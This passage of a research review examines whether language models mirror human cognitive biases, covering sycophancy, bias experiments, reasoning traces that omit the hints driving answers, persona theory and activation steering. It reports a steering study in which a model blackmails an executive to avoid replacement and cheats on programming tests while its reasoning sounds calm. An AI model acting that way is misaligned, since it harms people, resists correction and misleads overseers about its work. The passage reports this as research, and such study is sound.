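A model that favours whichever company it is told made it behaves like people who favour their own group, but changing the company's name in the prompt can change which one it favours. The Putin result may have a similar explanation. A prompt containing "you may freely choose" describes a writer who chose, and a model that continues the text consistently with that description may give more committed opinions afterwards. This explanation attributes the self to the character in the conversation and doesn't require the model to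 have a lasting one.

### Agreeing with the user

Of these tendencies, sycophancy matters most in practice because it affects ordinary conversations. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five leading assistants of the time. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised for a mistake they had not made, and Claude 1.3 did so on 98% of questions.

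Those models are now very old, but newer ones have the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Later that year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Related research has found that some forms of social persuasion that work on people also make models more likely to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

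People also agree with others to win approval, so sycophancy in language models resembles a human tendency. Models are post-trained to win the approval of human raters, which may explain why they are more sycophantic than people. People have a reason to hold back, because friends stop trusting the advice of someone who flatters them.

Sycophancy also makes belief tasks harder to separate from preference tasks. A model may calculate the correct answer and still abandon it when a user objects, so a reasoning test, where nobody objects, will overstate its accuracy in a conversation with someone who is confidently wrong.

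## Experiments that vary how much a model deliberates

An experimenter can hurry people or give them time, but cannot set how much they think. Researchers can control a reasoning model's deliberation more finely by limiting the length of its reasoning trace, so they can test the prediction that more deliberation weakens the biases psychologists attribute to fast thinking.

### Six biases and four thinking limits

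Kraishan ran this test in October 2026 on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' paired prompts, with five pairs for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing project because one has already invested in it). The seven models came from four families, and each reasoning model had a counterpart that did not reason. GPT-5.1's counterpart was the same model with thinking switched off. The reasoning models ran with limits of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). Kraishan ran each version ten times, making 12,350 calls in total.

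The limits poorly predicted how much the models thought, so Kraishan measured thinking by the number of tokens the models used.

| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | cannot switch off | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | cannot switch off | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

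Reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their absolute bias scores averaged 0.031 higher (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't show that reasoning makes bias worse. But any benefit is likely to be small, since the interval extends only to a reduction of 0.010 and typical scores were between 0.24 and 0.30. No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more tokens.

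The signed scores, which are positive when a model shifts in the human direction, were more surprising.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

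Only anchoring ran in the human direction (d = 1.89), and framing was reliably reversed. Escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion leaned in the opposite direction to humans in all seven models, but with five pairs each, none was statistically significant after correction for the number of biases tested.

A reversed bias is evidence against both broad mirroring, which predicts shifts in the human direction, and the rational-only view, which predicts hardly any shift. A framing score of −0.336 means that an irrelevant change of wording shifted the answer by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction to the human bias.

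The loss-aversion result is less clear, because the reversal may not be an error. Kraishan points out that someone maximising expected value would produce it on these pairs. In that case the difference between the two versions was relevant, and a score that ignores sign would count correct calculation as bias. Thinking could then make a model appear more biased by making it calculate better. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since none of the six biases individually changed reliably with the amount of thinking.

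The reversed framing effect also seems to contradict Chandramouli and Gernand, who found large effects in the human direction. One possible explanation comes from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a study of a model called Jev. Describing outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points on the original version of a framing problem, as the human bias predicts, but lowered it by 11 points on an edited version. If other models behave this way, they may follow the human pattern on scenarios that resemble the textbook problem and depart from it on Kraishan's managerial ones. But this evidence comes from a single model, whose actual choices hardly changed under either wording.

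Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect (p = .057). The result could hardly have been clearer with only five items, since a drop on all five gives p = .063 on a sign test. Kraishan contrasts this instruction with extra thinking, which did not reliably reduce anchoring. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because thinking could have had an equally small effect without the study detecting it.

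The study has other limits. Claude Haiku is the smallest model in its family, and GPT-5.1's thinking came to only about 117 tokens, or one short paragraph. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 thought for longer, but their counterparts were trained separately, so differences in training could have hidden an effect of thinking. The results are good evidence that a few hundred tokens of thinking do not remove these biases, but they provide little evidence about much longer traces or the leading models of late 2026.

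Other work on anchoring suggests why thinking might not help. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that anchoring effects in six open models mostly ran in the same direction as in humans, with large differences between models. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier experiments by Owusu and Feldman showed that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while unsure models follow it even when they are accurate. Thinking would then reduce anchoring only if it made the model more confident in its answer, and a question such as how much of a budget to spend on advertising gives it little basis for confidence.

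### Studies in which reasoning models did better

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenarios they wrote with psychologists. They measured a model's resistance to a bias as the share of its answers that did not show it. They report that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models of similar size, but showed no comparable gain on other biases.

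The full results are more complicated. The two models in the table named after DeepSeek-R1 are Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's output.

| Model | Framing | Anchoring | Average of eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, not a reasoning model | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.694 |
| QwQ-32B, preview version | 0.845 | 0.695 | 0.714 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 32B | 0.865 | 0.728 | 0.780 |
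| Llama-3.3-70B, not a reasoning model | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 70B | 0.717 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

QwQ-32B scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, and its gain on representativeness (judging people by how well they fit a stereotype) was nearly as large as its gain on framing. But the preview version of QwQ scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B on six of the eight, and reasoning training barely helped the Llama model with framing. The benefit seems to depend more on the model and its training than on whether it writes out its reasoning.

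Two differences in method help reconcile these findings with Kraishan's. Knipper and colleagues counted only answers in the biased direction, so a model whose answers shifted the opposite way would have appeared resistant. Their framing questions can also have correct answers. In their example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first is better, and a model that writes out its steps is likely to do the subtraction. Arithmetic can't determine how a manager should respond to a gain or a loss.

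Deliberation also appeared to help in simulated haggling. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models buy and sell 161 kinds of second-hand goods, and in some negotiations told the seller to open with a price above its target. This lowered GPT-4o's average score as a buyer from −0.04 to −0.41, on a scale where 1 means paying the buyer's target price and 0 means paying the most it would accept. Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, were less affected. However, this is a looser test of anchoring, because a seller's opening price is part of the bargaining and may reveal what the seller would accept, and a buyer that resists it may just be haggling well.

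*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery store, where each chose six products. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either off or high. Some saw a default option, some saw a nudge based on social influence, and the rest saw neither. High reasoning weakened the effect of defaults, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the effect of social influence, mainly in the smaller ones.

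This fits the version of selective mirroring in which thinking helps with only some biases. But the increase in social influence isn't necessarily irrational. Other shoppers' choices may be evidence of a product's quality, which a default by itself is not, and an agent that thinks for longer has more opportunity to take those choices into account.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) varied thinking effort in several models on 285 prompts to study their tendency to put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of two actions. Several models did this less with more effort, but the relation was not consistent across all of them. Inserting reasoning that prioritised protection made the models more likely to choose it, so the content of the reasoning can matter as much as its length.

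### Tasks on which thinking aloud harms people

People sometimes do worse at a task when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models, with and without written reasoning, on six tasks where psychologists had observed this effect. On three of them, the models also did worse when they wrote out their reasoning.

In the first experiment, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters, and the task is to judge whether a new string follows the rules. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and they do worse when they try to state them. GPT-4o saw 15 valid strings before each judgment. Its accuracy was 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would give 50%. Most other models also did worse when they reasoned first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

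The second task was to recognise a face among five similar ones, which people find harder after describing the face in words. All six models that could read images scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning, and the drop was significant in five. GPT-4o's score fell from 64% to 51%.

In the third, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the class of eight vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. People who try to explain the classes tend to look for a general rule and learn the exceptions slowly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get everything right when it answered directly. With written reasoning it needed 12.5, and it often stayed at about eight correct, the number the general rule gets right.

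The other three tasks gave different results:

| Task | Why thinking aloud harms people | Effect of written reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting that two statements contradict each other | They first explain how both could be true, and have no training in logic | GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94% on one set; Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus fell by 4 to 5 points |
| Judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant difference |
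| Choosing the best of four flats from many facts | They cannot hold all the facts in memory | Mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices |

This tests which limits models share with people. Writing out their reasoning should have harmed models on all six tasks if they copied the human pattern in general, and on none if they had only the benefits of human reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the harm carries over to models when it comes from language itself, which describes faces poorly and tends to favour simple rules over exceptions. They argue that it does not carry over when people are limited by a small working memory or a lack of training in logic, or when people rely on a sense of movement that models lack.

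These reasons give selective mirroring a definite pattern, but Liu and colleagues offered them partly as expectations and partly as explanations of the results, and they tested only three tasks on each side. To check that they had not picked bad tasks by chance, they compared their results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning. None of 100,000 random samples from those comparisons showed as large an average fall in performance.

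When the prompt explicitly told models to match licence plates, the harm disappeared and written reasoning did as well as direct answers. The models could use the right method in writing, but they did not choose it by default.

Newer models can also overthink. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about people's social intentions but could hurt on trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models failed more often on questions about other people's beliefs when their reasoning traces were longer. Hard questions could cause both long traces and wrong answers, but limiting thinking tokens also helped, so the extra thinking probably caused at least some of the failures.

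### Changes of mind that can be predicted

According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people mainly produce reasons for what they already believe, so thinking alone entrenches a view more often than it corrects one. They expect reasoning to work better in discussion with others.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested models for entrenchment using the fact that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals their current one. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

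Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and is waiting to hear whether a committee will support it. Committees support 80% of the bills that pass and 30% of those that fail. The chance of support is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Bayes' law gives the forecaster's later belief in each case:

- With support, it rises to 0.48/0.60 = 80%.
- Without support, it falls to 0.12/0.40 = 30%.

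The expected later belief is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as the starting belief. The forecaster knows that the belief will change, but the expected change is zero because a likely small rise balances a less likely larger fall.

A single change of mind cannot reveal entrenchment, since new reasons may well support the original view. He and colleagues therefore looked at many questions and fitted a line:

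later belief − first belief = M × first belief + constant

The slope M is the martingale score. If a model begins with beliefs of 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions and ends with 14%, 50% and 86%, its changes are −6, 0 and +6 points. The change rises by 6 points for every 30-point rise in the initial belief, so M is 0.2. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, relative to the average change. A zero score does not prove a model is Bayesian, because a model that raised every belief by ten points would also score zero.

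The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Another model rated how confident the reasoning sounded at each stage. With ordinary written reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had a positive score. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. At the Reddit rate, two initial beliefs 60 points apart would move about 6 points further apart in one step.

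Asking models to think critically made little difference to the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. It is hard to explain why the three negative scores all came from prompts that told the model to stick to its first view. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero, as Mercier and Sperber might have hoped. But in debates about papers, many models remained strongly entrenched.

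Excessive initial caution is an unlikely explanation for the positive scores on forecasting questions. A model that starts too cautiously, saying 60% when 80% would be justified, would get a positive score because it should move further in the direction it already leans. That movement would also make its beliefs more accurate, but higher scores went with worse accuracy, and forecasts from setups with a score of about 0.04 were worse than always answering 50%. The same explanation can't be checked this way for the Reddit debates, which have no correct answers.

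Entrenchment resembles a smoker's defence of smoking, but the text already in a model's context could produce it without any attachment to the first view.

### Traces that leave out the reason

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning, a longer reasoning trace may only justify that answer at greater length. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two tests for this, in which researchers replace the trace with dots or with a misleading argument and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same in both tests, it probably did not depend on the trace.

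Other researchers plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and, as Kraishan recounts, found that models could rationalise answers driven by cues they left out of their explanations. Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated this with reasoning models in 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". Models usually adopted the suggested answer and justified it, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A trace that never mentions an anchor is therefore weak evidence that the anchor had no effect, and asking again without the anchor is a better check.

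These rates depend heavily on the hint and on whether researchers check the reasoning trace or the final answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints more often than other models did, though the rate varied a lot between hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found acknowledgements in 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers.

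A reasoning trace can affect the answer even when it is incomplete. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' traces, such as a note to avoid mentioning Lincoln. The models usually followed these thoughts but seldom disclosed them. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed a plausible inserted thought 35.3% of the time and an extreme one 5.1% of the time. A model's failure to mention a cause therefore does not show that the trace had no effect, and a bias that enters the trace early may carry through to the answer.

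## Experiments on training and on internal activity

A model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer, so researchers have also looked for the sources of bias in other ways. Some retrain a model and check which biases change. Others record the numbers inside a model while it answers, then alter them.

### What text prediction rewards

Suppose that 60% of the people who discuss a certain puzzle online give the tempting wrong answer, and the other 40% give the right one. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that actually followed. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average penalty of

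−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67

If a model gives the wrong answer a probability of only 10%, its average penalty is more than twice as large:

−0.6 ln 0.1 − 0.4 ln 0.9 = 1.42

Pretraining penalizes a model least when the probability it gives to a mistake matches how often people make that mistake. It also rewards telling careful writers from careless ones, because a logic textbook will usually give the right answer to a puzzle that many people get wrong. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Abraham Lincoln. To continue his words well, a model needs something like a model of Lincoln himself, including what he believed and how he reasoned.

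A model also has to represent motivated tendencies, such as self-interest, to be good at predicting stories in which people act on them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes one such story, completed by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. A man secretly wants a job that a former colleague is also applying for, and when she asks him for a reference, he writes a lukewarm one.

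The argument shows how a good predictor of text could produce human errors, but not how often an assistant will. An assistant mostly answers in one voice, and post-training may make its answers more like those of the 60% or those of the 40%. Some biases may also leave few traces in text. For example, hardly anyone writes down what they would choose under two wordings of the same gamble, so a model would have to learn the framing effect from psychologists' reports or by combining what different people wrote about differently worded choices.

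### Post-training as the choice of a character

Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic propose an account of post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The idea has a long history, and Marks and his colleagues do not claim it as their own. Anthropic's short introduction to the theory, *persona selection model*, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

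The best evidence for the character account comes from training with unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. On the character account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, so the model makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The account also predicts that the effect should vanish if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because supplying it is then helpful. Experiments confirmed this, although the code was essentially the same. A theory in which training just strengthens whatever the model practises would not predict the difference.

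The account doesn't specify which kind of human's biases the Assistant should share. Marks and colleagues cite work in which the Assistant's internal activity was close to that of helpful, professional characters. Such a professional would presumably solve the bat-and-ball problem correctly, but might still be too polite to contradict a client. The Assistant would then mirror human irrationality selectively, making fewer calculation errors but often agreeing with users. However, this is a guess made after the results were known, and Marks and colleagues don't derive a list of biases that the Assistant should have.

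Marks and colleagues discuss behaviour that seems to count against their account, such as models ranking 9.11 above 9.9 or giving bizarre answers to altered riddles. They reply that a character can make mistakes because of its author's ignorance. If a novelist believes that water boils at 50°C, a chemist in the novel may say so too, and readers learn nothing about the chemist from the error. This explanation is plausible for each case, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any result will fit if human-like behaviour is attributed to the character and everything else to the limits of the program behind it.

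In one of their own examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that the statement was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions, and suggest that the model was trying to reconcile two conflicting ideas of the Assistant. Cheung and colleagues found a similar bias towards "no" in moral dilemmas and traced it to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A trained habit of answering "no" would explain the arithmetic example more simply, without assuming that there is a character behind it.

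People also disagree about how much the character explains. Some picture the underlying model as an alien creature with its own goals, which only plays the Assistant. Others see it as a neutral simulator and think any goals belong to the characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training teaches the model a simple mechanism for switching between characters. A developer who trained for user engagement might get a system that switches to whichever character keeps the user talking. The system would pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal. If this is right, a psychologist who studied each character separately would miss the cause of some sycophancy. Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is correct, and they think heavier post-training could make the character account less useful in future.

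### Swapping the instruction data

Experiments on training can test more directly where biases come from. Itzhak and colleagues build on their earlier paper *Instructed to Bias* (2024), which found that models often had stronger biases after instruction tuning than before. For example, Flan-T5 had stronger biases than T5, the Google model it was tuned from. These results did not show whether tuning had created the biases or only revealed ones that were already there.

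To separate these explanations, they took two pretrained models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B, and tuned each on both models' instruction data. OLMo-7B is an open model with public training data. T5's instruction data, Flan, combine over a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format. OLMo's, Tulu-2, consist of longer conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details like the order of the training examples, and scored every tuned model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

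A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, a point in 32-dimensional space. If biases come from instruction data, models tuned on the same data should be close together. If they come from pretraining, the models built on T5 should be close together, and so should those built on OLMo.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
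| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Pretraining affected the models' biases more than instruction data did. Models from different pretrained bases were about 12% further apart than models from the same base, while different instruction data added only about 4%. The researchers also shuffled the group labels 100 times. The real grouping by pretrained model did better than at least 95% of the shuffles, but the grouping by instruction data did not. Grouping by instruction data did pass this test when they compared answers scenario by scenario instead of averaging them for each bias, so the instruction data had some effect too.

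Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning makes only minor adjustments to biases that pretraining has established. Individual biases are less tidy, as these averages over three seeds show:

| Bias | OLMo, tuned on Tulu-2 | OLMo, tuned on Flan | T5, tuned on Tulu-2 | T5, tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
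| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing fits the pretraining explanation very well, because changing the finetuning data hardly affected it in either model. Loss aversion, by contrast, appeared in both models after finetuning on conversations and in neither after finetuning on Flan. With 32 biases, a few results like this could occur by chance, and the scores vary a good deal between seeds. Still, the loss-aversion result is a reason not to apply the overall conclusion to every bias.

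Belief bias is the content effect seen in syllogisms. Before any tuning, neither model had a significant belief bias on valid arguments, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After the developers' own full tuning, both had large biases in opposite directions, with scores of −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Swapping the models' tuning data did not reverse these directions, which suggests that something in each pretrained model determined how it would respond to tuning. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias. The term fits as long as it isn't taken to mean that the bias was already visible and tuning was harmless.

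The variation between random seeds was more worrying. Three copies of T5, tuned on the same data and differing only in the seed, scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 for the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue something because one owns it. A researcher who tested only one copy could therefore have reported either the human bias or its opposite. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually see the result of a single training run, so they cannot tell how much its biases would change in another run.

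To save computing power, the researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of additional numbers, instead of adjusting the whole model. This weakened some effects. For example, T5's belief bias was 0.50 after the original tuning but averaged 0.10 in the adapter version. Across all the biases, the new models' average scores correlated moderately with the originals' scores (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). However, six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other teams had tuned in full also grouped by pretrained model.

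The experiment also can't show that biased text was the cause. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text, and swapping instruction data leaves all of those differences in place. Song and colleagues list architecture as a separate source of bias. Many models process each word using only the words before it, which can favour items by their position regardless of the training text. The tuned models were also small and received no reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is now a large part of how developers train their best models.

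### A recent model before and after post-training

Anthropic's researchers have compared the pretrained and finished versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. In one of Marks and colleagues' experiments, a user says that a coin flip will decide between two requests, with heads meaning a probability question about dice and tails meaning help with poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. The finished model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants with the tasks and sides exchanged, it favoured the side that led to its preferred task, while the pretrained version usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

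In a person, expecting a fair coin to land the way one hopes would be wishful thinking. The model was predicting the user's words, not speaking as the Assistant, and nothing in the request called for a preference. Post-training seems to have introduced a human-like irrationality here that the pretrained version lacked. The likeness may be superficial, though, because developers train models heavily to avoid harmful text, and a model that has learned to avoid it in every context would also avoid "tails".

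The two versions were otherwise similar. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked both to choose between pairs of activities. The two versions' preferences correlated highly, except that the finished model chose unsafe and harmful tasks less often.

Post-training also seems to have made this model less sycophantic in the examples given. One user tells the model that it is the first presence that really listens, that family no longer matter, and that surely it won't recommend they spend less time together. The pretrained version wrote that it felt "honored" by the user's trust and hoped to maintain "our special connection", though it also expressed concern. The post-trained version described the user's isolation as a warning sign. Two or three examples can't establish a rate, but they complicate the common explanation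 that training for approval produces sycophancy, since developers can also train against it.

None of these experiments tests Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human feedback made models' preferences more human while their beliefs became more accurate. To test it, researchers would need to give the same gambles and probability questions to the pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model. They would also need several training runs of each version, because the random seed affected T5's results.

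### How to find and change a direction

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. To find how the model represents a property such as fear, researchers average the activations for many texts that have the property and subtract the average for many texts that don't. The difference, called a direction, is a pattern of changes in the numbers that tends to accompany the property.

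Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. If frightening texts average (3, 1) and neutral texts (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). Steering then means adding some multiple of the direction while the model is running:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 4) becomes (3, 4), and with α = −0.5 it becomes (1, 4). The second number stays the same, so in principle the researcher has changed only the model's fear.

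In practice, directions can overlap, which may explain content effects. Suppose a model represents validity by the direction (1, 0) and plausibility by (0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of plausibility then also adds 0.6 units of validity, so a believable conclusion will make an invalid argument look more valid. The 2025 paper *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* investigates an explanation of this kind. If this explanation is correct, pushing a model along the plausibility direction should change its verdicts on arguments whose wording stays the same.

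### Steering against cognitive biases

*CogBias* applies the method to four families of bias: errors of judgement such as anchoring, sensitivity to the order of information, social stereotypes, and a preference for the first answer on a list. Three models chose the first answer 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

The researchers first tested whether a simple classifier could use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to identify prompts that encouraged bias. It was right over 99% of the time, but this was because it had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only in the control prompts.

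They therefore wrote new pairs of prompts with the same structure. Both prompts in a pair described the same mental shortcut, but one recommended it and the other warned against it. The classifier was still right 97.8% of the time on average. This is a better test, but the prompts still contain different advice, so the classifier may be detecting whether the model has just read a recommendation or a warning rather than detecting a biased judgement in progress.

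Steering against these directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but this is weak evidence that the researchers had found the biases inside the model. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others.

Almost any strong enough steering probably disturbs whatever produces the biased answer. Qwen's results fit this, since steering it against errors of judgement lowered its scores on 25 tests of general ability by an average of 19 percentage points. Llama's scores fell by less than one point, so damage to the model's abilities can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment gives little reason to think that anchoring, for example, has its own location in either model.

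Ordinary instructions not to favour the first option made the models' choices much less dependent on position, but warnings about errors of judgement made accuracy slightly worse. *CogBias* likens the biases that are hard to correct to System 1 errors and the easily corrected ones to System 2 errors. A simpler explanation is that a model can easily follow an instruction to ignore the order of a list, but an instruction to ignore a misleading example doesn't supply the right estimate.

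### Emotion concepts and what they change

Sofroniew and colleagues obtained much stronger effects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion. For every emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text. Activity along the resulting directions depended on meaning and not just on emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous raised activity along the "terrified" direction.

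These directions affected what the model said it preferred. In choices between 64 activities, the model tended to prefer those that produced more "blissful" internal activity (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that produced more "hostile" internal activity (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 Elo points. On the usual chess scale, this would turn an even choice into one where the model picks the activity about 77% of the time. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered the rating by 303 points.

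Steering also changed how the model behaved. In one test, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model for this scenario because the final version too often recognised it as a test. In another test, the model must write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can cheat with a shortcut that passes the tests but gives wrong totals for other lists.

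| Change to the model's activations | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate", or more "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Each change was only a twentieth of the size of a typical activation. The results are more convincing than those of *CogBias* because adding the direction raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate, which a general disturbance would not do. In unsteered runs of six versions of the blackmail scenario, the model also resorted to blackmail more often in the versions that produced more "desperate" activity.

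When the researchers added "desperate" to the model's internal activity during the programming task, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. Its written reasoning was a calm discussion of formulas. This extends the earlier findings about unmentioned hints from influences in the prompt to an influence inside the model.

Steering also affected sycophancy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made the model agree more with users, while subtracting it made the model agree less but also made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence. Adding "loving" led it to suggest that the user might have "extraordinary intuition", and subtracting "loving" led it to reject the claim more bluntly than usual. The same directions apparently influence both the model's warmth and its willingness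 to agree, so a developer who reduced them to curb sycophancy would also lose some of the warmth.

These experiments show more directly than any comparison of prompts that activity along a direction can change a model's behaviour. But the direction may represent more than its label suggests. The "desperate" direction also made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, and urgency alone might be enough to produce the cheating.

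These effects may not resemble human emotion, because the directions came from fiction that the model itself had written. They capture how the model portrays desperate characters, and real people under pressure may behave differently. Some effects also don't fit a simple theory of good and bad moods. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, and so did adding a large amount of "angry", which led the model to tell the whole company about the affair instead of using it to bargain. The arrangement of the directions does correlate with human ratings of how pleasant (0.81) and how intense (0.66) emotions are, but Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a much simpler analysis of the words might show the same.

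The model differs clearly from people in at least one way. Someone who has had a fright usually stays on edge for a while, even when the conversation moves on. The model's emotion activity mostly followed the passage it was currently reading or writing, and the researchers found no lasting state that belonged to the Assistant. Earlier text can still affect later answers, because the model can look back at a frightening passage when it becomes relevant. But while a person's bad mood often spills over into an unrelated task, there is no good reason to expect the same of the model.

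## Large-scale comparisons with human responses

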